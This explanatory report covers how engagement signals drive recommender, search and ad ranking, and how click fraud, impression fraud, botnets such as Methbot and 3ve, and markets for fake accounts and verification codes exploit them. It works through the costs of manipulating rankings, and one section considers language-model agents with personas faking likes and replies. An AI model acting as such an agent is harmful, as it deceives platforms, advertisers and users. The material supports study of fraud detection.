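# Fake Engagement by AI Agents and the Reward Signals of Recommender and Ranking Systems

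## How clicks, likes and views become reward signals

Search engines, social networks, video sites and online shops show each visitor a small selection from a very large stock, and most of them choose it with software that learns from what earlier visitors did. Recommender systems pick items for a particular person, such as the next video or the posts in a feed. Ranking systems put search results or advertisements in order, and one piece of software often does both jobs. These systems learn from engagement, which means recorded actions such as clicks, views, likes, follows, shares, streams, votes and reviews. Fake engagement is engagement that somebody produces to move a metric, with no interest in the content. Sellers of fake engagement have long used simple scripts and low-paid workers, and they can now also use programs that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

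### From one click to the next ranking

Suppose a news site shows a headline to a reader, which counts as one impression. If the reader clicks, the site's servers log the click with the item, account and time. Software then divides the headline's clicks by its impressions to get its click-through rate (CTR), so 20 clicks in 1,000 impressions give a CTR of 2%. If other headlines have lower rates, the site shows this one to more people, and their clicks go into the same log. Clicks are the system's reward signal here, meaning the measured quantity that engineers train or tune it to increase. The log doesn't record why someone clicked, so a click raises the CTR by the same amount whether it comes from a bored reader, an interested one or someone hired to click.

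That amount depends on how the CTR is estimated. *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*, by Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, lists several methods: averaging over a fixed stretch of time, over a fixed number of recent impressions, over the impressions since a certain number of clicks ago, or over the whole history with older impressions counting for less. If the true rate stays constant and there is enough data, all of these settle close to it, but they respond differently to a sudden burst of clicks. One extra click moves the estimate by a percentage point over a window of 100 impressions, and by a hundredth of a point over a window of 10,000.

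A site often has to choose among headlines before it knows much about any of them. Engineers use a bandit algorithm for this, which repeatedly chooses an option, receives a reward only for the one it chose, and balances trying options against using the best so far. A simple version shows the headline with the highest CTR 90% of the time and a random headline the other 10%. A headline that falls behind early then gets few impressions, so its estimated CTR has few chances to recover. A few fake clicks in the first hour may therefore affect the choice of headline more than the same number a week later.

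If a site also records which account clicked, a click on one item can change how the site ranks others. Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of similar users or on which items occur together in those records. If many accounts that played song A also played song B, the system starts recommending B to other listeners of A. Accounts paid to play both songs leave the same record as accounts whose owners like both. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes a range of methods, from simple popularity counts to models of a single person's behaviour, with collaborative filtering in wide use.

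### Ranking advertisements by bid and click-through rate

The path from click to ranking is easy to follow in advertising because every step has a price. Starting in 1998, the startup Goto.com let advertisers bid for the top places beside its search results. Google changed the rule when it relaunched AdWords in 2002. *Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008) explains that the slot goes to the advertiser whose bid multiplied by predicted click-through rate is highest, though many other factors also play a part.

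Suppose advertiser A bids $1.00 per click and has an estimated CTR of 2%, while B bids $1.50 and has an estimated CTR of 1%. Over 1,000 impressions, A's ad should bring in up to $20 from 20 clicks, and B's up to $15 from 10 clicks. A therefore wins the slot despite its lower bid. In the one-slot auction that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, A's price per click is B's bid times B's CTR, divided by A's CTR. Here that is 1.5 cents divided by 2%, or 75 cents.

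Daswani and colleagues call each click an "implicit vote" on the relevance of the advertisement to the search, and a few fake clicks can change a close ranking. On a page with room for several advertisements, B's still gets impressions below A's. If 14 of B's last 1,000 impressions draw a click instead of 10, B's bid times its CTR rises to 2.1 cents against A's 2.0, and B moves ahead of A. Those four extra clicks cost B at most $6. Fake impressions can also change the order without any clicks. A program that repeatedly loads pages with A's advertisement and never clicks on it lowers A's CTR. With 20 clicks in 2,000 impressions, that rate is 1%, and A falls behind B. Daswani and colleagues call such page loads impression spam and note that a malicious advertiser might use them to influence the auction. Both methods work only if the advertising network fails to filter out the fake traffic before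 it computes the CTR.

### Ranking a feed by predicted engagement

Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven major platforms. The core of the ranking is usually a weighted sum of predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

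X, formerly Twitter, is the platform whose workings outsiders can see best, because it has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the 2025 release. When a user opens the For You feed, software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. A model then predicts, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, with 15 predictions in all. The post's base score is

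score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

and later steps scale it up or down. A reply by someone the user does not follow, for example, keeps about 56% of its score under the code's default settings. The release set all 30 weights to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could tell which actions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

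X disclosed more about its ranking in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Business Insider reporter's reading of the new code, in which a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5 and a copied link about 20. If a post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of a copied link, the like and the reply each add 0.05 to its score. The copied link adds 0.10, half the total, even though it is the least likely of the three.

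These weights change over time. In one reading of Twitter's 2023 release that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like; in the August 2026 figures, it counts about ten times as much. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like has since risen to 0.708. Anyone who fakes engagement for a living has reason to follow such changes, since they affect which action is most worth faking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* named gaming as one potential risk of publishing the code.

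When a ranking is based on predictions, a fake like affects it only indirectly. The score depends on what the model predicts a particular user will do, so a stranger's like matters only as far as it changes that prediction, which it often can. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the inputs used to predict whether a user will like a post, including how often people like the post compared with how many times Facebook has shown it. This is a click-through rate for likes, and fake accounts can raise it the same way B raised an advertisement's CTR.

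### Why engagement stands in for what platforms want

A platform wants its users to find things that interest them, to be satisfied, to buy and to come back. Most of this is invisible or takes weeks to show, whereas a click is logged immediately and takes almost no effort to collect. Clicks work fairly well as a stand-in. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Several platforms with long-running tests of this kind saw the same pattern, though the difference can't be attributed to engagement signals alone, because the normal feeds in such experiments also used quality scores and other terms.

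Engagement is still a loose stand-in for what users want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown to each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked the users which they wanted to see. Users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. Both differences are small, and the participants were crowd workers, younger than Twitter's users in general, so the study is better evidence that engagement and preference differ than of how much they differ across the platform.

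In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta engineers describe asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb had marked as a match, viewers said 48.3% were. The figure was 63.2% for a model that Meta trained on the survey. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news preferences, feeds that followed participants' stated preferences had less in common with the engagement-maximizing feed than a random feed did.

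*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues from earlier work that surveys reflect what people want more closely than engagement does, but few users answer them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms usually survey a random sample of users, while anyone can click, and that engagement can be gamed. But Meta's survey model takes the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs, so fake engagement that distorts those predictions could presumably affect the survey model too.

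The gap matters because anyone who can raise the measured quantity gets the reward, whether or not the thing it stands for has improved. Facebook once switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, and the biggest effect came from removing the rules against clickbait and pages that exist to carry advertisements. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that clickbait was good for the site. YouTube had a similar problem with clicks, and in 2012 it began to optimize for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term.

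### Four ways to raise a metric

A musician who wants more streams can write better songs. The platform hopes for this response, in which the stream count rises along with the quality of the music.

The musician can also bait real people with a misleading title or a plea to share. Bait can reach a large audience through engagement alone. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for particular American identities. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. X now labels posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. Mick reads the code as meaning that such posts may lose the points for those actions, but could not confirm that the penalty is in use.

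The musician can also pay or organize real people to press play. Immorlica and colleagues mention cheap labour in India as a source of fraudulent clicks that software can hardly tell from honest ones. Businesses that sell such work are called click farms. Finally, the musician can use automated accounts instead of people.

Fake engagement covers hired or coordinated people and automated accounts. It excludes bait, even when bait makes a feed worse, because the person who clicks on a misleading headline does want to know what is behind it. This distinction depends on intent, which makes it hard to apply. A fan who plays an album on repeat all night to lift it up the charts is a borderline case. Daswani and colleagues, who worked on advertising fraud at Google, write that nobody can know with complete certainty that a given click is fraudulent, since the intent exists only in the mind of whoever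 clicked or wrote the clicking software. The advertising industry therefore uses a broader term, invalid traffic, for impressions and clicks that should not cost the advertiser anything, whether they come from fraud or from accidents such as a double click.

### Scripted bots and language-model agents

A scripted bot follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as opening a page, waiting a few seconds, scrolling and clicking. The programmer can add random pauses and rotate among accounts, but the bot does the same thing whatever the page says. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as browsing, posting or voting. Researchers call it a generative agent when it plays a simulated person.

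An AI agent reads the page, so its clicks can depend on the content. It can also write text and keep a persona and a memory, so an account posing as a jazz fan can go on liking jazz for months. *SimUSER* (2025) gives agents personas and lets them browse simulated recommender systems, so that engineers can test a design without real users. On film data from MovieLens, the agents were more satisfied with the output of advanced recommendation methods than with random or merely popular films, as real people tend to be. A scripted bot's likes would show no such preference unless somebody programmed it in. The agents were tested only in simulation and had no reason to deceive anyone, so the result leaves open how well agents pass for people on a live platform.

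The ability to write matters where platforms give the most weight to written engagement. A reply on X counts about as much as ten likes, so a program that can write a plausible reply to any post offers buyers something a clicking script can't. This advantage is limited because copying a link, the heaviest action in X's August weights, requires no writing, and an agent needs a language model call for each decision, while a script costs almost nothing to run.

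Most of what researchers and platforms know about fake engagement comes from scripts and click farms. The lessons about how the learning system works still apply to language-model agents, since click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions no matter who clicks. But agents may not share the habits of older fakes, such as repeating themselves, so lessons based on those habits may not apply.

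## Click fraud: faking the clicks that advertisers pay for

Click fraud means clicking paid advertisements without any interest in them, in order to earn money, drain a rival's budget or alter a ranking. How each kind works depends on who pays whom when somebody clicks.

### Who earns money from a click

Advertisers on search engines usually pay per click. When an ad appears on the search engine's own results page, the search engine keeps the money. In 2003 Google launched AdSense, which let the owners of other websites, known as publishers, show its ads for a share of the revenue. Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, put the typical split at 70% for the publisher and 30% for the search engine, so a 50-cent click earns the publisher 35 cents.

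A publisher can pass the ads on to smaller sites, which can pass them on again, and everyone in the chain keeps part of the payment. The search engine deals only with the first site and may not know the last one exists. Pearce and colleagues found chains of up to 13 web domains. Under other contracts, advertisers pay per thousand impressions, which is common for banners and videos, or per action, such as a sale.

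### Inflating income, draining budgets and changing ranks

A publisher can inflate its income by setting up a website, joining an advertising network and clicking on the ads, or getting somebody else to do it. The network charges the advertiser for every click it accepts and gives the publisher a share, so the site needs no real readers. Daswani and colleagues describe publishers who fill their pages with search terms that attract high bids, in text the same colour as the background. Visitors can't see the words, but the network's software reads them and places expensive ads on the page.

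Draining a rival's budget exploits the daily limits that advertisers set. Suppose a plumber pays $10 per click and has a limit of $200 a day. After 20 fake clicks, the plumber's ad disappears until the next day, and a competitor who made those clicks has one fewer bidder to compete with. If this goes on for months, the plumber may decide that the ads aren't worth the money and stop bidding, which lowers the price for the remaining advertisers. Budgets run out faster on expensive search terms. Datamation, a technology news site, reported in 2004 that four advertisers were bidding $100 per click for "mesothelioma", a cancer that can bring lawyers large fees.

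The person clicking need not be a competitor. In 2006 an angry blogger urged readers to search Google for a Japanese term for cash loans and click on the results to drain the budgets of credit card companies. Daswani and colleagues report that some users clicked the same ad dozens of times. Readers soon lost interest and the attack stopped.

Rank manipulation, which means raising one's own click-through rate or lowering a rival's, can be very cheap. In the earlier auction between advertisers A and B, B had to pay for fake clicks on its own ad, but it pays no advertising charge for loading pages that carry A's ad. If A's ad has 1,000 impressions, another 334 without a click lower its click-through rate enough to put B ahead. *Fraudulent Activity in Online Advertising* (Springborn and Barford, 2013) gives a price of $12 for 10,000 scripted page loads, so B could overtake A for about 40 cents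 if the network looks only at recent impressions and filters out none of the fakes.

Publishers who inflate their own clicks can also use fake impressions. Extra page loads lower the site's click-through rate, the share of ads shown that are clicked, which would look suspicious if it were unusually high.

### When faking pays

A faker's average profit on each fake is

profit = (payment per fake × survival rate) − cost per fake

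where the survival rate is the share of fakes that the network accepts and pays for. Datamation cited an Indian newspaper report of companies that paid workers up to $200 a month to click on ads. If a worker clicks for 200 hours a month, that is $1 an hour. Daswani and colleagues use the example of a publisher who earns 10 cents for a click that takes ten seconds. At that speed the worker makes 360 clicks an hour, at a cost of 0.28 cents each.

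Suppose the network discards 95% of these clicks. The remaining 18 still bring in $1.80 an hour, which leaves 80 cents after the worker's wage. The business breaks even if the network pays for ten clicks an hour, less than 3% of the total, so clicking can stay profitable even when the network catches nearly all fake clicks.

Lower payments also help. If each click earns one cent and takes 20 seconds, the same worker can earn at most $1.80 an hour, and more than half of the clicks must be paid for to cover the wage.

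The formula leaves out the risk of losing the account or going to prison. In *ViceROI* (2013), Dave, Guha and Zhang reason that click fraud has to earn a higher return on investment than honest business to make up for that risk. They built a detector on this idea and used it to catch six very different kinds of click fraud at a large advertising network.

### From hired workers to infected computers

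In the early 2000s, people did much of the clicking by hand. One search consultant told Datamation that in 2004 dishonest competitors still accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the problem, and more technically skilled fraudsters for the rest. Click farms hired workers, and paid-to-click websites recruited anyone willing to click for a tiny share of the proceeds. These sites told members how to make their clicks look genuine, for example by staying on a page for at least 30 seconds. Many were also pyramid schemes, in which members paid to join and rarely earned much.

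Scripts can generate clicks without paid workers. By the middle of the decade, anyone could buy clicking programs such as FakeZilla and I-Faker. These programs sent their clicks through anonymous relays called proxies, so the clicks seemed to come from many IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Google's staff wrote that they could still recognize this traffic.

Malware gave fakers access to ordinary people's computers and their home internet connections. Datamation's columnist noted in 2004 that infected home computers already sent up to 80% of spam, and asked what would stop hackers from using those computers to click on ads. Daswani and colleagues cite research from 2007 that put the rent for a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, at a few cents per computer per week.

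Pearce and colleagues wrote in 2014 that ad networks could easily detect click farms and stand-alone scripts. But *Click Fraud in Digital Advertising*, a 2021 survey of the research, describes four generations of bots and reports that all four are still in use. The simplest send requests from a few IP addresses and can't run the code on a web page. The most advanced replay mouse and touch movements recorded from real people.

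### Clickbot.A and ZeroAccess

The botnet Clickbot.A grew from about 100 computers in May 2006 to more than 100,000 by mid-June. Daswani and Stoppelman could study it closely for *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* (2007) because its operator had left a backup of the controlling program on a public web server.

The bot worked inside the Internet Explorer browser, so its requests looked like those of an ordinary user. About every 15 minutes it contacted the operator's server to get a search term and the address of a fake search engine the operator had set up. It chose a link there and requested permission from the server to click it. The server denied permission once an IP address had made 20 clicks. Many of the permitted clicks went through a relay that hid their origin and then to a small search engine that carried Google's ads. The bot then clicked a random link on that page. If the link was an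 ad, the advertiser paid Google, Google paid the small search engine, and the small search engine paid the operator, who was posing as a business partner.

Daswani and Stoppelman calculated that the damage to Google was at most $50,000. They multiplied 100,000 computers by 20 clicks each, a 10% chance of reaching a page with Google ads, a 50% chance of clicking one, and a price of $0.50 per ad click. The total works out to at most 50 cents per computer, before the companies in between took their shares. The actual damage was lower because the price and the chance of reaching a Google ad were both below these estimates, and Google marked all clicks that fit the pattern as invalid. The 20-click limit made each computer hard to notice but also capped its earnings, so the operator opened many small accounts with different search engines.

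ZeroAccess was much larger, with an estimated 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. One of its programs opened a hidden browser window, visited a publisher's site, clicked an ad, waited for the advertiser's page to load and closed the window. Another, which Pearce and colleagues named Serpent, waited for the computer's owner to search for something and click a result, then sent the browser to an advertiser in the same line of business. These clicks came from real people, who might buy something from the advertiser.

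Pearce and colleagues used an attempt to shut the botnet down as a natural experiment. On December 5, 2013, Microsoft and Europol cut off the servers that directed the clicking. Within hours the operators distributed a new version, and some of the clicking resumed. A large advertising network gave the researchers its click records for these days. They looked for traffic sellers whose clicks collapsed when the servers went down. They also considered whether the clicks picked up with the new version and how many came from parts of the internet with known infections. Because honest sellers can also lose their clicks suddenly, for example when an advertising budget runs out, the researchers inspected about 2,000 suspects by hand and kept only 54.

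Pearce and colleagues are highly confident that those 54 sellers produced more than 100,000 clicks a day. Their estimate for the whole botnet is much rougher. They doubled the figure to allow for suspects they could not confirm, then multiplied it by five because about a fifth of a small sample of Serpent's clicks had passed through their partner network. This gave a million clicks a day, worth $100,000 a day at 10 cents each. They call the estimate a "best guess" and could not tell how much of the money reached the botnet's owners.

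The network was already paying less for this traffic, because it cut the price per click for sellers whose visitors rarely converted (bought something or signed up). Some of the 54 sellers had only a third of the conversion rate of a random sample. Serpent seems to have raised conversions a little, but not enough to avoid the lower price. The operators gave up the day after the shutdown, then returned in March 2014 using only automatic clicking.

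### Fake impressions: pay-per-view networks, Methbot and 3ve

When advertisers pay per impression, fraud does not require clicks. Springborn and Barford (2013), in *Impression Fraud in Online Advertising via Pay-Per-View Networks*, set up three news websites with dummy ads and bought visitors for them. They looked at 34 sellers, ordered 110,000 visits from five of them for about $230 in total, and received 69,567.

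Most of these seem to have come from real people's browsers. The sellers paid ordinary websites to run code that opened a second window behind the visitor's and loaded the buyers' pages in it. One seller loaded 11 pages at once, ten of them in zero-height frames. After Springborn and Barford began recording ad sizes, they found that in 46.5% of ad views the ad had zero height or zero width, so nobody could have seen it.

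They found the code of a few sellers on tens of thousands of websites and estimated that these networks produced about 500 million fake impressions a day, costing advertisers $180 million a year. They observed the method of faking directly, but the totals depend on outside estimates of each site's traffic and an assumed price for the ads.

That price is about $1 per thousand impressions, so we can test the profit condition on a real purchase. Springborn and Barford paid a seller called TrafficMasters $70 and received 41,640 visits, 58% of which loaded all four ads on the page. A publisher with paying advertisers would have earned up to $97 from those pages, so the purchase would have made a profit if the network accepted more than about 72% of the impressions. Faking 10-cent clicks would stay profitable at a much higher detection rate.

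American prosecutors have since taken two large impression schemes to court. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* (2021), describes Methbot, which Aleksandr Zhukov ran from 2014 to 2016. Zhukov's company took money from advertising networks to place video ads on websites. He rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres instead of infecting home computers. He also leased 765,000 IP addresses and registered them under the names of major American internet providers so that they seemed to belong to homes and businesses. The servers loaded real ads on blank pages and reported the pages as belonging to *The New York Times* or one of thousands of other publishers. Zhukov's software also simulated a viewer who moved the mouse, stopped videos halfway through and was logged in to Facebook.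 Companies paid more than $7 million for these impressions. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The 3ve scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2018, used more than 1.7 million infected computers. According to the same office's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* (2022), hidden browsers on these computers loaded ads on invented pages that posed as parts of 86,000 real websites. The operators checked whether security companies had flagged each computer as fraudulent. Businesses paid more than $29 million for the fake views, or about $17 per infected computer over almost three years. Two of the three defendants pleaded guilty and the third remained at large. These figures are probably more reliable than the ZeroAccess estimates because they are based on what businesses paid, not extrapolated from a sample of clicks.

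### BadBox 2.0 and the rental of home connections

The best-documented recent operation is BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, including many internet-connected TVs. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) says that criminals used malware already installed on the devices for large-scale ad fraud. Google sued 25 unnamed defendants, whom The Hacker News (2025) places in China. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* sets out Google's claims under computer-fraud and racketeering laws. Preliminary injunctions are issued before any trial, so these claims have not been tested as the evidence against Zhukov was.

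Newer malware can infect a device earlier than Clickbot.A did. Clickbot.A reached some of its computers through a malicious program disguised as a game, which the owner had to download, while BadBox devices were already infected when people bought them. In November 2026 Google accused a manufacturer, Videostrong, of building a backdoor into 1.3 million TV boxes. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, reports that separate groups paid for access, some to commit advertising fraud and others to run proxies.

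A proxy on a home device lets a paying customer send traffic through that household's internet connection. Zhukov had to forge registrations to make his servers look like homes, but a faker can now rent real home connections. *Google Breaks Up Ad Fraud Botnet Hitting Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) describes a proxy network of two million devices, known as NetNut or Popa, whose fake clicks drained small companies' advertising budgets. A language-model agent in a data centre could presumably use the same connections without its own botnet.

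Rijo (2026), in *Explaining botnet*, puts BadBox 2.0's output at five billion fake ad requests a week. Across ten million devices, that is about three requests an hour per device, which an owner is unlikely to notice. Not every request leads to a paid impression, so the number doesn't show how much the operators earned.

### Habits that recur across the schemes

Fakers concentrate on the events that somebody pays for. Clickbot.A and ZeroAccess faked clicks because advertisers paid per click, while Methbot, 3ve and the pay-per-view networks faked impressions. Springborn and Barford recorded only 190 mouse movements, clicks and similar events in almost 70,000 visits, though faults in their tracking code may explain part of the low count. Serpent is a partial exception because it delivered people who could go on to buy something, but even these conversions had a cash value because they affected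 the price of a click. Daswani and colleagues warn that paying per action is no safer if the action costs little, because a bot can download a free trial as easily as it can click.

Fakers also spread their activity over many identities. One of the pay-per-view sellers delivered 17,205 visits from 17,075 IP addresses, and Methbot had about 380 addresses for every server. TrafficMasters reused addresses more, delivering 41,640 visits from only 14,489. Fakers also multiply the accounts and websites that receive the money. Clickbot.A used many small accounts, and 3ve used 86,000 websites. The Japanese protesters who clicked the same ad dozens of times did not try to hide, but they also had no income to lose.

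The cases give weaker support to the idea that fakers copy only the features that networks check. Methbot imitated mouse movements and logins but left its pages blank. The pay-per-view sellers used real browsers, yet one delivered visitors only in the first ten minutes of each hour, and another sent them at a steady rate day and night, although real traffic falls while people sleep. Fakers often have to guess what a network checks. Google, for example, still sends discarded clicks to the advertiser's page, so the clicker can't tell that they were discarded. The evidence is also biased, because researchers and prosecutors can describe only the schemes that somebody caught. Those schemes failed to copy something, and better imitations may have escaped notice.

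If fakers copy no more than they need to, they will use language-model agents only where simpler bots fail and the payment covers the extra cost. Suppose an agent's model calls cost one cent per page. The agent can profit from 10-cent clicks if the ad network accepts more than 10% of them. A page with four ads at $1 per thousand impressions brings in 0.4 cents, so the agent would lose money there even if the network accepted every view.

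## The market for fake views, likes, streams and reviews

People who want fake likes rarely make their own. A shop owner, musician or political consultant orders them from a website, and several other businesses also earn money from the order.

### From a phone number to a like

Most large platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message. Few people have more than a couple of phone numbers, so this check ought to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts. SIM farms get around it by keeping racks of devices that each hold dozens or hundreds of SIM cards, and selling the codes that come in. A farm can use one card for hundreds of platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It recovers the cost of the card by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profits from codes for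 the many smaller ones.

Some sellers don't need a SIM card, because certain websites display every message sent to their phone numbers, and anyone can use those numbers to open an account. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that use of these numbers for fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions, and that some of the website operators seemed to have close ties to sellers of phone-verified accounts. Other sellers pay people to open accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a job on a site for small paid tasks that asked workers to open and hand over more than 2,000 YouTube accounts. Workers earned nothing for an account that prompted a request for phone verification. Because a different person opened each account, a detector that looks for many accounts with one creator would miss them.

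Panels are retail websites that sell engagement in standard packages, such as 100 comments or 1,000 views, and deliver it from accounts that they control or can use. Small vendors resell accounts that others made, while large ones handle everything from verification to customer support.

Panels usually take payment in cryptocurrency, so investigators can see part of their income. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit followed ten payments to ten sellers. It could reliably trace only four, because payment companies had mixed the rest with other customers' money. One seller, apparently Russian, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. The other two had received less than $45,000 combined. These sums are much smaller than the $29 million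 that businesses paid for 3ve's fake ad views, but each seller's total covers only one cryptocurrency address, and a seller can use many.

The buyers are harder to identify. The fake accounts in the same study mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams, commercial offers and other non-political material. Some also followed Indian politicians or shared attacks on Argentina's president, and in 2025 accounts on four platforms promoted videos and posts that praised China's armed forces. The researchers could not tell who, if anyone, had paid for this. Some of it may be camouflage, since an account that follows only paying customers would look odd.

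### What the price of a fake account reveals

Sellers of fake accounts compete, so their prices should stay fairly close to their costs. If a platform adds a check that costs ten cents to get past, the price of an account should rise by about ten cents. The price is therefore evidence of how hard it is to create fake accounts on the platform, and outsiders can observe the price without the platform's help.

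Google accounts in 2014 fit this reasoning well. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014), in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, bought 4,695 of them over ten months. Slides on the same research by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, put the cost of passing the older checks at $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop software) solved by people and $5 per thousand email accounts. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times more than others. Sellers then found they could use free internet phone numbers, and the price dropped by 30 to 40% until Google penalized the phone carriers they abused most.

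The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) now tracks a related price, that of a single verification code, every day for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced it to the research literature in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in the journal *Science*. They identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and took prices from four or five of the top ten. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the index weights each price by the number of codes on offer:

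average price = (price A × stock A + price B × stock B + …) ÷ total stock

If one vendor lists 900 codes at 5 cents each and another lists 100 at 55 cents each, the average price per code is 10 cents. These are asking prices, and a vendor may never sell most of its stock.

In the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon. Telegram codes cost $0.89 and WhatsApp codes $1.02. WhatsApp codes cost more because users can see one another's phone numbers, so someone who wants to pose as a Brazilian voter needs a Brazilian number. By contrast, a Facebook account opened with a Russian number can post about an American election without most readers noticing. The tenfold price gap therefore does not show that WhatsApp is ten times harder to enter than Instagram. The Star's *How much does an army of bots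 cost?* (2025) reports the same price difference between apps that show phone numbers and apps that hide them.

Demand affects these prices too. The Cambridge team found that the price of Telegram codes rose by an average of 12%, and that of WhatsApp codes by 15%, in the 30 days before 61 national elections, presumably because political campaigns needed local accounts. The team found no link between elections and prices for six other platforms, including Facebook and X.

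Price differences between countries mostly reflect the cost of SIM cards and the rules for buying them. Codes for Japanese numbers averaged $4.93 and Australian ones $3.24, against $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Where a platform hides the number, a buyer can choose the cheapest country, so the lowest price measures the barrier better than the average does. Changes in the law can also cut off supply. Vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others.

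Vendors' quality can also differ in ways that listed prices don't show. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. At 8 cents a code, with no refund for failures, a working account costs 38 cents from the first vendor and about 9 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from the kind of phone number used. Many platforms recognize and block cheap virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's.

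Assuming that each account needs its own phone number causes an error in the other direction. *Identity Amortization* (2026) applies the 2014 prices to a seller who uses each SIM card for five accounts. A code for a single account cost 14 cents, and the email address and CAPTCHA added about 0.6 cents. Sharing a 14-cent card among five accounts lowers the total per account from 14.6 cents to about 3.4 cents, so an estimate based on the price of a code would be more than four times too high.

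The prices of finished accounts raise similar doubts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X, 6.7 for YouTube, 7.2 for TikTok, 8.6 for Facebook, 11.6 for Bluesky and 71.5 for VKontakte, a Russian network. They also tried to automate registration. They could not do so on VKontakte, which accepts registrations only through its mobile app, so its high price fits the theory. Instagram's low price doesn't fit, because Instagram demanded a CAPTCHA and TikTok didn't, yet Instagram accounts cost a ninth as much. Instagram accounts also cost far less than the average Instagram code, so the sellers presumably shared phone numbers or found a way to avoid the check. Prices are probably better evidence of changes over time on one platform than of differences between platforms.

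### How much bought engagement survives

An account's price covers only the cost of getting onto a platform. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, the research body in Riga that published the study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, has also tested since 2019 how long bought engagement lasts. Between September and November 2025, its team registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and bought likes, comments, views, shares and followers for them from ten sellers. The team identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the engagement. It counted the engagement left on each post after four weeks and looked up the fake accounts after five.

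By then the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024, 14% in 2022 and about 20% in 2021. This is an unweighted average of seven rates, so VKontakte counts as much as Facebook. Without VKontakte, the 2025 average would be 43%, still far above the averages for earlier years.

The engagement itself lasted longer. The table shows the percentage still online after four weeks in each round, followed by the percentage of fake accounts removed in 2025.

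| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.53 | 98.52 | 99.49 | 93.48 | 79.40 | 39 |
| X | 74.23 | 83.43 | 82.27 | 61.91 | 43.41 | 82 |
| Instagram | 91.80 | 96.01 | 99.94 | 98.62 | 84.03 | 22 |
| TikTok | 99.69 | 84.77 | 97.33 | 99.85 | 68.13 or 83.13 | 4 |
| VKontakte | – | 99.96 | 99.92 | 99.32 | 70.35 | 96 |
| YouTube | 97.17 | 92.38 | 90.00 | 78.71 | 56.20 | 55 |
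| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100.00 | 55 |

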